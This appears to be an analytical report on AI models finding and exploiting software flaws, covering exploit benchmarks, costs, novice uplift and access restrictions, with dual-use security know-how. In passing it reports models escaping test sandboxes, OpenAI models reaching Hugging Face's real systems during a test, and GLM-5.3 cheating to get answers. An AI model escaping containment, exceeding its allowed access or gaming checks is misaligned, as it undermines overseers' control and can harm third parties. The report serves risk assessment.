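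An attacker can cheaply reduce the risk of ending up with no exploit by trying more candidates. Six would cost about $3,200 and give a 96% chance of at least one exploit, while nine would cost about $4,700 and give a 99% chance. Real candidates aren't fully independent, because flaws in the same part of the kernel may all fail against the same defence, so a cautious attacker would budget for more candidates. However, the $526 cost per candidate includes drafting fixes, which an attacker doesn't need.

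The cost of a single successful run can be misleading. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview a thousand times for a total of less than $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network, and the run that found it cost under $50. As they point out, the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Someone who wanted a flaw of that quality should have expected to pay for roughly the full thousand runs, though even that estimate is loose because it rests on one success.

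The search also produced several dozen lesser findings. If there were about 40, each cost up to $500, close to OpenAI's $526 per candidate. The similarity may well be a coincidence, because the two searches used different models, targets and standards for what counts as a finding. Neither figure is the price of an attack. The OpenBSD flaw can take a machine offline but doesn't give anyone control of it.

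Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel thousands of times without producing a remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues don't give the cost of those scans. If each run cost about as much as in the OpenBSD search, Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars, and a remote kernel exploit in April would have cost more than that, by an unknown amount. A low price for local exploits is therefore poor evidence about the price of remote ones.

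### One exploit or all of them

Defenders have to fix every exploitable flaw, because an attacker who holds just one can still become root. They also can't tell when they have found them all. OpenAI's October run covered 7% of the kernel's code, and searching all of it at the same price per line would cost about $17 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the system chose the code most likely to contain flaws and would have found fewer to reproduce and exploit in the rest. Even a complete search would miss flaws that the model couldn't detect. The model used in July found 166 exploitable flaws, and a stronger one found 948 in October.

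Finding a flaw and drafting a fix are also only the start of the defender's work. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, wrote that OpenAI had "found and fixed" the flaws, but most of the fixes were still drafts. An attacker doesn't have to fix anything, but does have to do work that OpenAI didn't, such as getting a foothold on the target, adapting the exploit to the target's version of Linux and staying unnoticed.

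Defenders have one advantage of scale, because a single fix can protect every machine that installs it. Fixes also make the attacker's search more expensive. Suppose attackers and defenders draw on the same pool of flaws with similar tools, and every flaw is equally easy to find. Fixing half of the flaws only doubles the expected cost of a usable exploit, to about $2,560, so partial progress does little to deter attackers. Fixing 90% raises the cost tenfold, to about $12,800, because nine out of ten exploits that the attacker would have found no longer work. Fixing 99% raises it to $128,000, well above the contest prizes.

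### Are kernel exploits still scarce?

OpenAI's run is strong evidence that a shortage of experts no longer limits the supply of local exploits against an ordinary Linux system for anyone with a comparable model and a system to run it. Even if the omitted costs raised the $1,280 tenfold, the total would still be less than the lowest contest prize. According to gagarin0, researchers also found at least ten techniques that experts hadn't seen before in a sample of 166 exploits.

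The change matters most for the less serious attackers whom scarcity used to keep out. Many might spend a few thousand dollars on an intrusion but could never have hired an exploit developer. Whether they benefit depends mainly on access to a model this capable, and OpenAI hadn't released the one it used.

Exploits for hardened systems are still much harder to get than exploits for a standard desktop, and remote exploits probably are too. An analyst who rates an attacker as less dangerous because it has no kernel exploit now needs to know which kind of exploit it lacks, and for which system. An attacker without an exploit for a local flaw on a standard installation may simply not have spent the money yet.

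## What do controlled tests show, and what do they leave out?

Most of the results so far come from AI companies that tested their own models on targets they chose. Benchmarks allow a fairer comparison because every model gets the same tasks under the same rules. University researchers designed the main benchmarks for exploits but depended on AI companies for access to the strongest models.

The benchmarks stop at different points on the way to a real attack. The easiest task is to trigger a known flaw, which usually means making the program crash. An attacker then has to use the flaw to gain a partial capability, such as reading memory that should be off limits. Several of these capabilities together may let the attacker take full control and run any code they like. A model that can do all this with a known flaw may still be unable to find a new one. Even with a working exploit, the attacker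 still has to get into a network, move between machines and reach the data they want.

### Triggering a known flaw

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, tested whether AI could trigger 100 Linux kernel flaws. All came from Google's kernelCTF contest, so people had already exploited them. The AI system received the patch for each flaw, an unpatched kernel on a virtual machine, and tools for reading code and debugging. It had up to ten hours per flaw and no internet access. A kernel crash counted as success.

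GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, triggered 56 of the 100 flaws on the first attempt. Attempts took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average. A second attempt at all 100 triggered 52, including seven new ones, and a third attempt at the flaws still not triggered added one more. Further attempts added none, leaving the total at 64. On another set of 85 flaws, the system triggered 67%, in an average of 17 minutes. The best earlier tool, a fuzzer called SyzDirect, had triggered 42% of the set from which those 85 came, and its successes took nearly 12 hours on average.

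The hardest flaws to trigger were race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way. The model triggered 7 of 24 race conditions (29%) and 49 of the 76 other flaws (64%). Use-after-free flaws were also harder to trigger than reads or writes past the end of a memory area. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that no version of their system had triggered and found that the model had got the cause at least partly wrong in eight. In one of these, the patch led the model to identify the wrong object in memory as the one the flaw corrupted.

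The commit message, the developer's note that accompanies a patch, made a large difference. The model triggered 6 of the 8 flaws whose messages explained how to trigger them, 44 of the 79 whose messages mentioned a problem without explaining how to trigger it, and 6 of the 13 whose messages did neither. These groups are small and may differ in other ways, but Pu and colleagues also repeated the test with every commit message hidden. The model then triggered 39 flaws from the code change alone, down from 56. Kernel developers could therefore slow attackers somewhat by writing vaguer messages, but administrators also use the messages to judge which patches are urgent.

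### From a crash to a partial capability

KEX-bench, introduced in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model can go beyond crashing the kernel and do things that help an attacker take control of the machine. It has 25 tasks based on 20 Linux flaws and 20 tasks based on 20 Windows flaws. A Linux task might require the model to find where the kernel sits in memory, read or overwrite protected memory, or make the kernel jump to a chosen address. Every Windows task requires it to write a chosen value to a chosen place in the kernel's memory. A separate program checks the result, so a crash or a false claim of success doesn't count.

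Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results. With only a description of the flaw and the patch, it solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks and 1 of the 20 Windows tasks. When it also received a working trigger, it solved 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks. Triggering the flaw was therefore much of the difficulty on Linux, but on Windows the model failed at most tasks even with a trigger.

Jang and colleagues warn that the two halves of the benchmark also differ in the capability required, the tools provided and whether the model can read the source code. The gap in results therefore doesn't establish that Windows is safer. Attackers who target Windows do lack its source code, but the benchmark can't show how much of the gap this explains.

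Results also vary by chance from run to run. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the tasks with a trigger. It solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks in each run, but solved 21 of them at least once. An attacker who makes five attempts at each task would therefore solve many more than the model's average score of 41% suggests. Repetition was less useful on Windows, where five runs together solved only 7 of the 20 tasks.

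Opus 4.6's result of 23 out of 25 is surprising because the same model almost never produced a complete exploit in Anthropic's tests. Partial capabilities are evidently much easier to get than full control.

### Full control

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 patched flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It had one two-hour attempt, and the standard mitigations were off in the base setting. To succeed, it had to retrieve a secret it could reach only by running code without permission.

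| Model | Successes through the intended flaw | Successes through any flaw | Kernel successes, mitigations off | Same kernel tasks, mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 1 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues count only successes through the intended flaw in their main score, because they want to compare models on the same task. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the second column is a better guide to danger. It is also some evidence that models can find flaws themselves, though weak evidence because, as they note, models may already know about flaws in old versions of software.

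Mythos Preview exploited 6% of the kernel flaws in ExploitGym, compared with at least 21 out of 100 in Anthropic's n-day test, but the tests had different rules. Anthropic let the model choose the 40 most promising flaws and use others as well, whereas ExploitGym assigned each flaw and rejected exploits that used a different one. Some of ExploitGym's 898 flaws are also impossible to exploit. Its designers estimate that 60–70% are exploitable, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress. If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview's overall success rate rises from 17% to 27% when only exploitable flaws are counted.

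In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) used fewer flaws and recorded how far a model got with each one. They gave models the patches for 41 flaws in V8, left all its usual defences on, and allowed three attempts of up to 300 turns each. (A turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool.) Software then checked for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The table shows how many flaws a model reached each level with.

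| Model | Triggered the flaw | Partial capability inside V8's sandbox | Capability outside the sandbox | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox, which confines a flaw's effects to one area of memory, stopped nearly every model except Mythos Preview. Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the test software occasionally prompted the models to keep going or wrap up. Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 16 flaws in that version. Cheng and colleagues combine the two versions and report 21 of 41, so this widely quoted figure is the best of six attempts. GPT-5.5 reached full code execution on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it with OpenAI's programming tool, and on two according to later leaderboard figures in The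 Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

Full code execution in this test means control of the V8 process, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking over one browser tab. An attacker would need to do more to control the whole computer. Mythos Preview was also expensive. At about $204 per attempt, its 123 attempts in the main test cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. Five months later, OpenAI paid slightly less than $1,400 for the average kernel exploit, including the cost of finding the flaw.

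### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the abilities of Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached one conclusion about exploiting flaws and another about finding them.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The sceptics had been misled partly because some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models, which both scored close to the maximum.

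The case for a real jump in exploitation is strong, because ExploitGym and ExploitBench both support it and outside researchers designed both tests. The case is weaker for the Linux kernel, where GPT-5.5 exploited nearly twice as many flaws in ExploitGym as Mythos Preview did. The seven-month lead over the earlier trend is also modest in a fast-moving field. If that trend had continued, models would have reached the same level by about November 2026.

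Finding flaws is harder to assess. The best models had nearly mastered every public benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at how many flaws organisations reported. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that lets selected organisations use Mythos Preview on their own software. Mozilla, one of the participants, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw.

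Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on them. Epoch AI gives two pieces of evidence. First, the startup AISLE claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Second, in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four false reports. The maintainers had already used several other AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that the new model was better.

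Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Recognising a flaw is easier when somebody has already picked out the right code, as Heelan's test of o3 showed. The curl result may mean that the older tools were just as good, or that curl had few flaws left to find. In Carlini's kernel search, by contrast, older models found far less than Opus 4.6, so one generation can make a large difference. A proper test would give an old and a new model the same code and budget.

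Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview and earlier models are all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages over them are fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws are serious. These advantages could matter a lot in practice. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people the time of checking it themselves.

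### Whole networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete an intrusion from start to finish. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines with flaws that an attacker has to exploit in sequence. AISI places the model on the network and gives it an objective, and the model has to find the whole route itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models on these multi-step attacks.

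One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Epoch AI reports that in another, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even a 7% success rate would be useful to a patient attacker, provided that failed attempts didn't alert anyone.

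A comment in dgavey's Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* quotes AISI's list of the ranges' limits. Nobody defends the networks, and AISI installed security software but didn't set it to block attacks. AISI recorded the alerts a model triggered but didn't lower its score for them, so a model could score well without avoiding detection. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

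### Scores since the spring

Newer models have overtaken all of the models that produced these figures. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June and described it as modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 on CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular in which a model has to complete an attack from start to finish.

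OpenAI published ExploitBench scores when it released GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, lists them as 78% for Mythos 5, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages must include credit for partial capabilities, because Mythos Preview reached full code execution on only about half of the flaws. They also don't match the public leaderboard, where Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of 16 capabilities, or 62%. The scores are useful for comparing the three models with one another but not with the earlier results. They suggest that OpenAI had nearly closed the exploitation gap that Epoch AI found in June.

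Later Anthropic models improved further. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal tests. It also did much better than Claude Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic reports that it is better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

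Researchers have responded with harder tests. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tests models on 100 flaws from 53 projects. The models get each program as a software company would ship it, before and after the patch, with no source code or description. Exploitation under these conditions was possible but unreliable. On a subset of 20 tasks, access to the patched version raised the number of successes from two to five. With standard defences switched on, the AI system could still exploit two of 20 programs that it had exploited without them.

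### Which way the limits push the results

Testing models with standard defences switched off makes them look more dangerous than they are. Wang and colleagues turned these defences back on for every ExploitGym task that a model had solved. Mythos Preview's 157 successes fell to 45, and GPT-5.5's 120 fell to 21. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because models often fail at tasks they have solved before. In the Patch-to-PoC test, the model triggered 56 flaws at the first attempt but failed to trigger 11 of them at the second. Failures at that rate would explain only a small part of the drop.

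Supplying the flaw also exaggerates the danger from zero-days, because a real attacker would have to find the flaw first. It is much more realistic for n-days, since a real attacker can start from the public patch. ExploitGym makes the task easier than a real attack by providing a working trigger, which a patch rarely includes, but harder by leaving out the patch, which an attacker would have.

By contrast, limits on time and attempts make tests understate what models can do, especially the strongest ones. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task instead of two. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks at the end. Weaker models usually fail for other reasons. In KEX-bench, only 9% of failed Linux attempts with a trigger came close to the limit on the number of actions. A short test therefore also understates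 how far ahead the best models are. Using several models helps as well. All the ExploitGym runs together, including the longer ones, solved 239 tasks.

Models may have seen published exploits for these flaws during training, which would inflate their scores. Pu and colleagues looked for this by comparing flaws from before and after their model's training cutoff. The model triggered 59% of the older flaws and 52% of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But with only 100 flaws, the comparison could have missed an advantage of 20 percentage points. Lee and Brumley made copying harder by changing the memory layout between checks, and they gave no credit for the fixed addresses in 429 submissions. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation, but it seems unlikely in at least one case, because Mythos Preview carried out an approach that Lee had once discussed with another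 expert and rejected as too complex.

Whether memorisation is a problem depends on the threat. Someone attacking an unpatched server gains as much from a remembered exploit as from a new one, so the inflated score may still be an accurate measure of the threat from n-days. It would overstate the threat from zero-days, because there are no known exploits for a model to memorise.

The AI companies also switched off their safeguards for most of these tests, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any ExploitGym task, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before its first action. That test used ordinary requests, though, so it didn't measure how well the filters work against someone trying to get around them.

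In OpenAI's October search, the system had to find the flaws itself and the standard defences were on, which removed two of the benchmarks' main limits. It still produced hundreds of root exploits, so those two limits give little reassurance about the strongest current models when it comes to local attacks on an ordinary Linux desktop. But the October search, like the benchmarks, had no defender, so it doesn't show how the models would do against one. ExploitGym lets a model reset the target after a failed attempt, whereas on a company's server the same failure might crash the machine and lead an administrator to investigate.

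## How much skill does an attacker still need?

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning as based partly on the view that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors. This could mean that a novice can do what only experts could do before, that an expert can do the same work in less time, or that one operator can run hundreds of attempts at once and need only a few to succeed.

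Threat estimates depend on whether AI speeds up existing experts or enables newcomers. Suppose 1,000 people can write kernel exploits, a number within RAND's range, and each writes four a year. If AI makes them all ten times as fast, the yearly total rises from 4,000 to 40,000, but every exploit still comes from the same 1,000 people. If AI instead lets 9,000 newcomers write four a year each, the total is also 40,000, but analysts had ruled out nine in ten of the people who can now write an exploit. Running many attempts at once lets each capable person try more targets, but it needn't change the number of capable people.

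### Beginners with working exploits

Anthropic has made the strongest claim about what novices can do with AI. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to search overnight for flaws that would let them run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried this, how many failed, or which programs they chose, so the story shows that a non-specialist can succeed but not how often. Many good programmers also have "no formal security training". An engineer at an AI company can read code and set up a test machine, and has colleagues whose job is writing exploits. Those colleagues had already built a setup for running the model on a piece of software, though it's unclear whether the engineers used it. The engineers also had a model that almost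 nobody outside the company could use, and they presumably didn't pay for failed runs, which can be expensive. Anthropic's search of FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

A beginner would not need all of this support. A beginner can tell whether an exploit works by running it, without understanding why it works. The outside specialists who checked 198 of the model's reports gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time, so a beginner could probably have relied on the model's judgement of severity. More important, a criminal beginner might lack the engineers' access to the model, their budget and their ordinary competence at programming.

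Lee Jia Jie's case is better documented, but he was less of a novice than he first appears. In his own account, STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), he calls the internship his first look into the Linux kernel. It produced a root exploit for CVE-2026-53264 that worked in all ten final tests, and later one for a different flaw. But before he searched for new flaws, he had analysed some patched ones and written an exploit for another. He was also working at what Mascellino describes as an offensive security firm, which probably wouldn't take on an intern without some talent for the work. He doesn't mention a mentor, though experienced colleagues were presumably available.

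Jia Jie wrote that AI was so effective at finding flaws that working on new ones felt more like analysing known ones. He spent more time on how to run the search and less on studying the kernel's internals, which he partly regretted. Turning the flaw into a dependable exploit still took much debugging and judgement, and the exploit needs adjusting for each kernel version. AI seems to have given a large uplift to a capable trainee who was already learning the trade, letting him get results within one internship that would once have taken much longer training.

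Eleven people registered for the contest's Linux category, and three of them won all the prizes before his turn.

### Where experts were still needed

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when the AI gets stuck. The Arizona State University team used Claude Opus 4.6 to help search the Linux kernel and found about 200 distinct crashes, more than 20 of which now have CVEs. One of the flaws, which was over four years old, won $10,000 in Google's kernelCTF contest. The team ran the model as an agent, so it could use tools and decide on its own next steps. It worked out the cause of the crash from the prize-winning flaw in several hours with no manual effort, although the flaw depended on timing and the crash report contained few clues.

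The agent had much more trouble with the exploit. One of the kernel's defences stopped each attempt before the flaw became useful, and the agent spent two days failing to get around it. A human expert then studied the code and found a way past the defence through an unrelated part of the kernel. The agent completed the remaining steps only after the experts had also corrected its choice of techniques. Bajaj and colleagues explain that the agent had to try a known technique and fail before it could tell that the technique didn't fit, whereas a trained person can often rule it out in advance. They conclude that complex flaws on a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps.

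A beginner would have been stuck after those two days. The agent had also started with a collection of public and private techniques that the experts had compiled, which few beginners have.

But this is a single exploit, and the model was poor at exploitation even by last spring's standards. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 exploited only one kernel flaw, while GPT-5.5 exploited 22. In October, OpenAI's automated search produced 21 root exploits that worked in kernelCTF's own hardened setup. The conclusion was therefore probably true of the model the team used but out of date for the strongest models by the time the paper appeared.

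Expertise may still determine whether an attacker can exploit one particular flaw, since most of OpenAI's 948 flaws did not yield a root exploit in the hardened setup. But an attacker with hundreds of flaws to choose from can skip the hard ones.

A researcher at the security firm Hacktron ran similar tests with two AI models and found that the newer one needed much less expert help. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* describes days of work with Claude on an attack that combined two known flaws. According to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, this took about 20 hours of hands-on guidance and cost around $2,283, and the target was an outdated version of Chrome's underlying software. Three months later, Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra needed only "limited nudges" to exploit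 a recent version of Chrome and take over the part of the browser that handles web pages. An expert still gave those nudges, and a beginner might not have known which ones to give.

### How much faster experts have become

XBOW, another security firm, combined three previously unknown Chrome flaws into an attack that runs code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loads a web page. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the work took six days in August, used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and cost about $40,000 in AI charges. Google paid its top reward of $250,000 for it. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the researcher who built the chain with AI agents, estimated that before language models existed, a team of four would have needed six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months of specialist labour.

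The comparison somewhat overstates how much time AI saves, because XBOW had been preparing since January. Its first full Chrome chain took two months. By August the team was building exploits from interchangeable parts and kept spares, one of which it needed because Google already knew about one of the flaws. The two months are a fairer basis for judging how much time AI saves a team that starts from scratch, and they are still three to four and a half times as fast as Dolan-Gavitt's estimate for the work without AI. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, from another specialist team, Calif, describes a five-flaw Chrome chain that took three months of part-time work this spring, also with AI.

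At XBOW, the agents did most of the hands-on work. They read through Chrome's code, tried out ideas and produced early versions of the exploit. People chose the target, gave the agents background information, questioned their findings and picked the parts to combine. Those tasks don't require writing much code, but they do require good judgement about what is likely to work, which usually comes from experience. A beginner who spent the same $40,000 on the same model might have got few useful results.

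This division of labour fits a broader measurement of how much expert time AI replaces. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, ran with ten professional security experts. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the tasks that would take an expert about three hours. Since 2024, the length of task that models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months. If that pace has continued, the length would have reached about ten hours within ten months. A browser chain that once took years of combined labour is still far longer than that, so somebody has to divide it into pieces the AI can handle, as experts did in XBOW's case.

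### The parts of an attack an exploit doesn't supply

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a US consultancy that does a lot of defence work, divides an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, getting in, establishing a foothold, stealing credentials, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and achieving the objective. A kernel exploit covers one stage, gaining higher privileges. A beginner with such an exploit still has to get in, avoid being noticed and turn the access into something of value.

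AI can help an attacker gain initial access to a system. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the security firm Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to search for flaws in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. In just over ten hours, and for about $25, the model found a flaw and turned it into a way to run code on the server without an account. The firm had adapted its prompt from one that OpenAI published for a mathematics problem, which suggests that the prompt itself contained little security expertise. As with Anthropic's $50 run on OpenBSD, though, $25 is the price of a run that worked, so it is little guide to how many runs a beginner should expect to pay for.

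There is less evidence about staying hidden, because the UK institute's simulated networks had no defenders. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which is responsible for Australia's national cyber defence, noted that in those tests Mythos Preview often failed to progress and needed further guidance when a network was more complex or divided into separate zones, especially between office computers and industrial equipment. The agency concluded that expert users still had an important effect on results.

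Models released since then may need less guidance. Booz Allen reports that one leading model completed the whole attack by itself against a real network, but that network may not have been well defended, and the consultancy has a commercial interest in alarm about AI attacks. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). This incident is harder to dismiss because the models accessed a real company's system without a human expert directing them towards it. But these were some of the strongest models in the world, run by their developer, and a beginner would have very different resources.

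None of the tests covers making money from access. A ransomware gang has to work out which files the victim can't do without, negotiate, collect payment and move the money without being identified. Mistakes at these stages can send people to prison. A beginner with root on a company's server lacks the practice that an established gang has at these stages.

Many criminals also have little need for new exploits. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers succeed often enough with flaws that have been public for years and won't do extra work unless they have to. By mid-September Sanabria had seen no rise in the use of zero-days. This is a good reason not to expect an immediate wave of AI-made zero-days, but the skill attackers need could still fall overall, because AI may also make old flaws easier to use. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI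 quickly if it becomes able to carry out entire attacks.

### When volume replaces skill

An unskilled attacker can use AI to make up for a low success rate by making many attempts. Suppose a competent gang attacks 20 companies by hand and gets into five of them. A beginner whose automated attacks succeed only 1% of the time would get into ten companies out of 1,000. At $25 per attempt, that would cost $25,000, which is a lot for a teenager but not for a criminal business.

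This works only for attackers who don't care which company they hit. If they want to break into one particular bank, a 1% chance isn't much use, and repeated failures may alert the bank. Success would also create work, since ten break-ins mean ten victims to extort, and the beginner may not know how to do that.

Volume can also help against a single target, by letting the model think longer or try more approaches. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that Mythos Preview kept improving in the UK tests as it received more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. It infers that attackers' capability will depend increasingly on how much computing power and time they have. If so, a rich but unskilled attacker gains a good deal more than a poor one.

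### Who can get a capable model

If the model does most of the technical work, access to it substitutes for skill, and AI companies have some control over access. Anthropic's staged release, Project Glasswing, was meant to let selected organisations repair important software before attackers had a similar model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they have an interest in presenting the approach as a success.

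OpenAI releases models more widely but varies what they will do for different customers. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a request for a tool to access protected browser data on a Mac. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request both with the ordinary safeguards on and in an access tier called Daybreak Blue, but a specialised model in a higher tier, Daybreak Red, complied. This protection depends on how well OpenAI checks who its customers are, because a criminal with a stolen account or a convincing front company could look like a legitimate tester.

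Restrictions must also allow legitimate security work, which often looks the same as preparation for an attack. XBOW and Searchlight Cyber both used GPT-5.6 Sol. Techzine notes that OpenAI allows fairly broad security use of that model, unlike Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.

An open-weight model removes most of this control. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, no lab can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public. The same article reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an outside evaluation.

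Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026. Z.ai delayed the release of the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A summary of the launch on Tabbit explains that the company had trained the model to find flaws and was surprised when it also became much better at exploiting them. If the two abilities tend to develop together, a developer may find it hard to release a model that helps only defenders. The summary gives these scores:

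| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | Not given | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | Not given | 76.5% | 78% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 | Not given |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 | Not given |

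GLM-5.3 matches the closed models at finding flaws but is well behind them at exploiting them, and extra time helps the closed models more. Even so, it solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks in two hours as its predecessor did. GLM-5.3 also succeeded at multistage attacks in an outside test by the security company Irregular, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

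AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated in October that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That is longer than the four-month lag in general capabilities that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported for May.

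Barry's estimate uses an index of several tests, so the lag may be different for exploitation alone. If the six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the comparison is with early 2026, when Opus 4.6 was the strongest Claude model. But Opus 4.6 solved only 15 ExploitGym tasks, while GLM-5.3 solved 105. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, solved 120 and 157. On this test, GLM-5.3 was therefore a little over four months behind, assuming everyone ran the test the same way.

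Uren argues that progress in open-weight models makes the debate about restricting Mythos Preview moot. That progress does make restriction temporary, but four to seven months could still be valuable if defenders use the time to install fixes.

### What an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM-5.3

Epoch AI tested this more directly in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six new versions of Firefox, starting from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model succeeded against all six, at about $1,000 each. A user would only have had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The model diagnosed its own crashes, abandoned approaches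 that didn't work and combined several steps when one wasn't enough.

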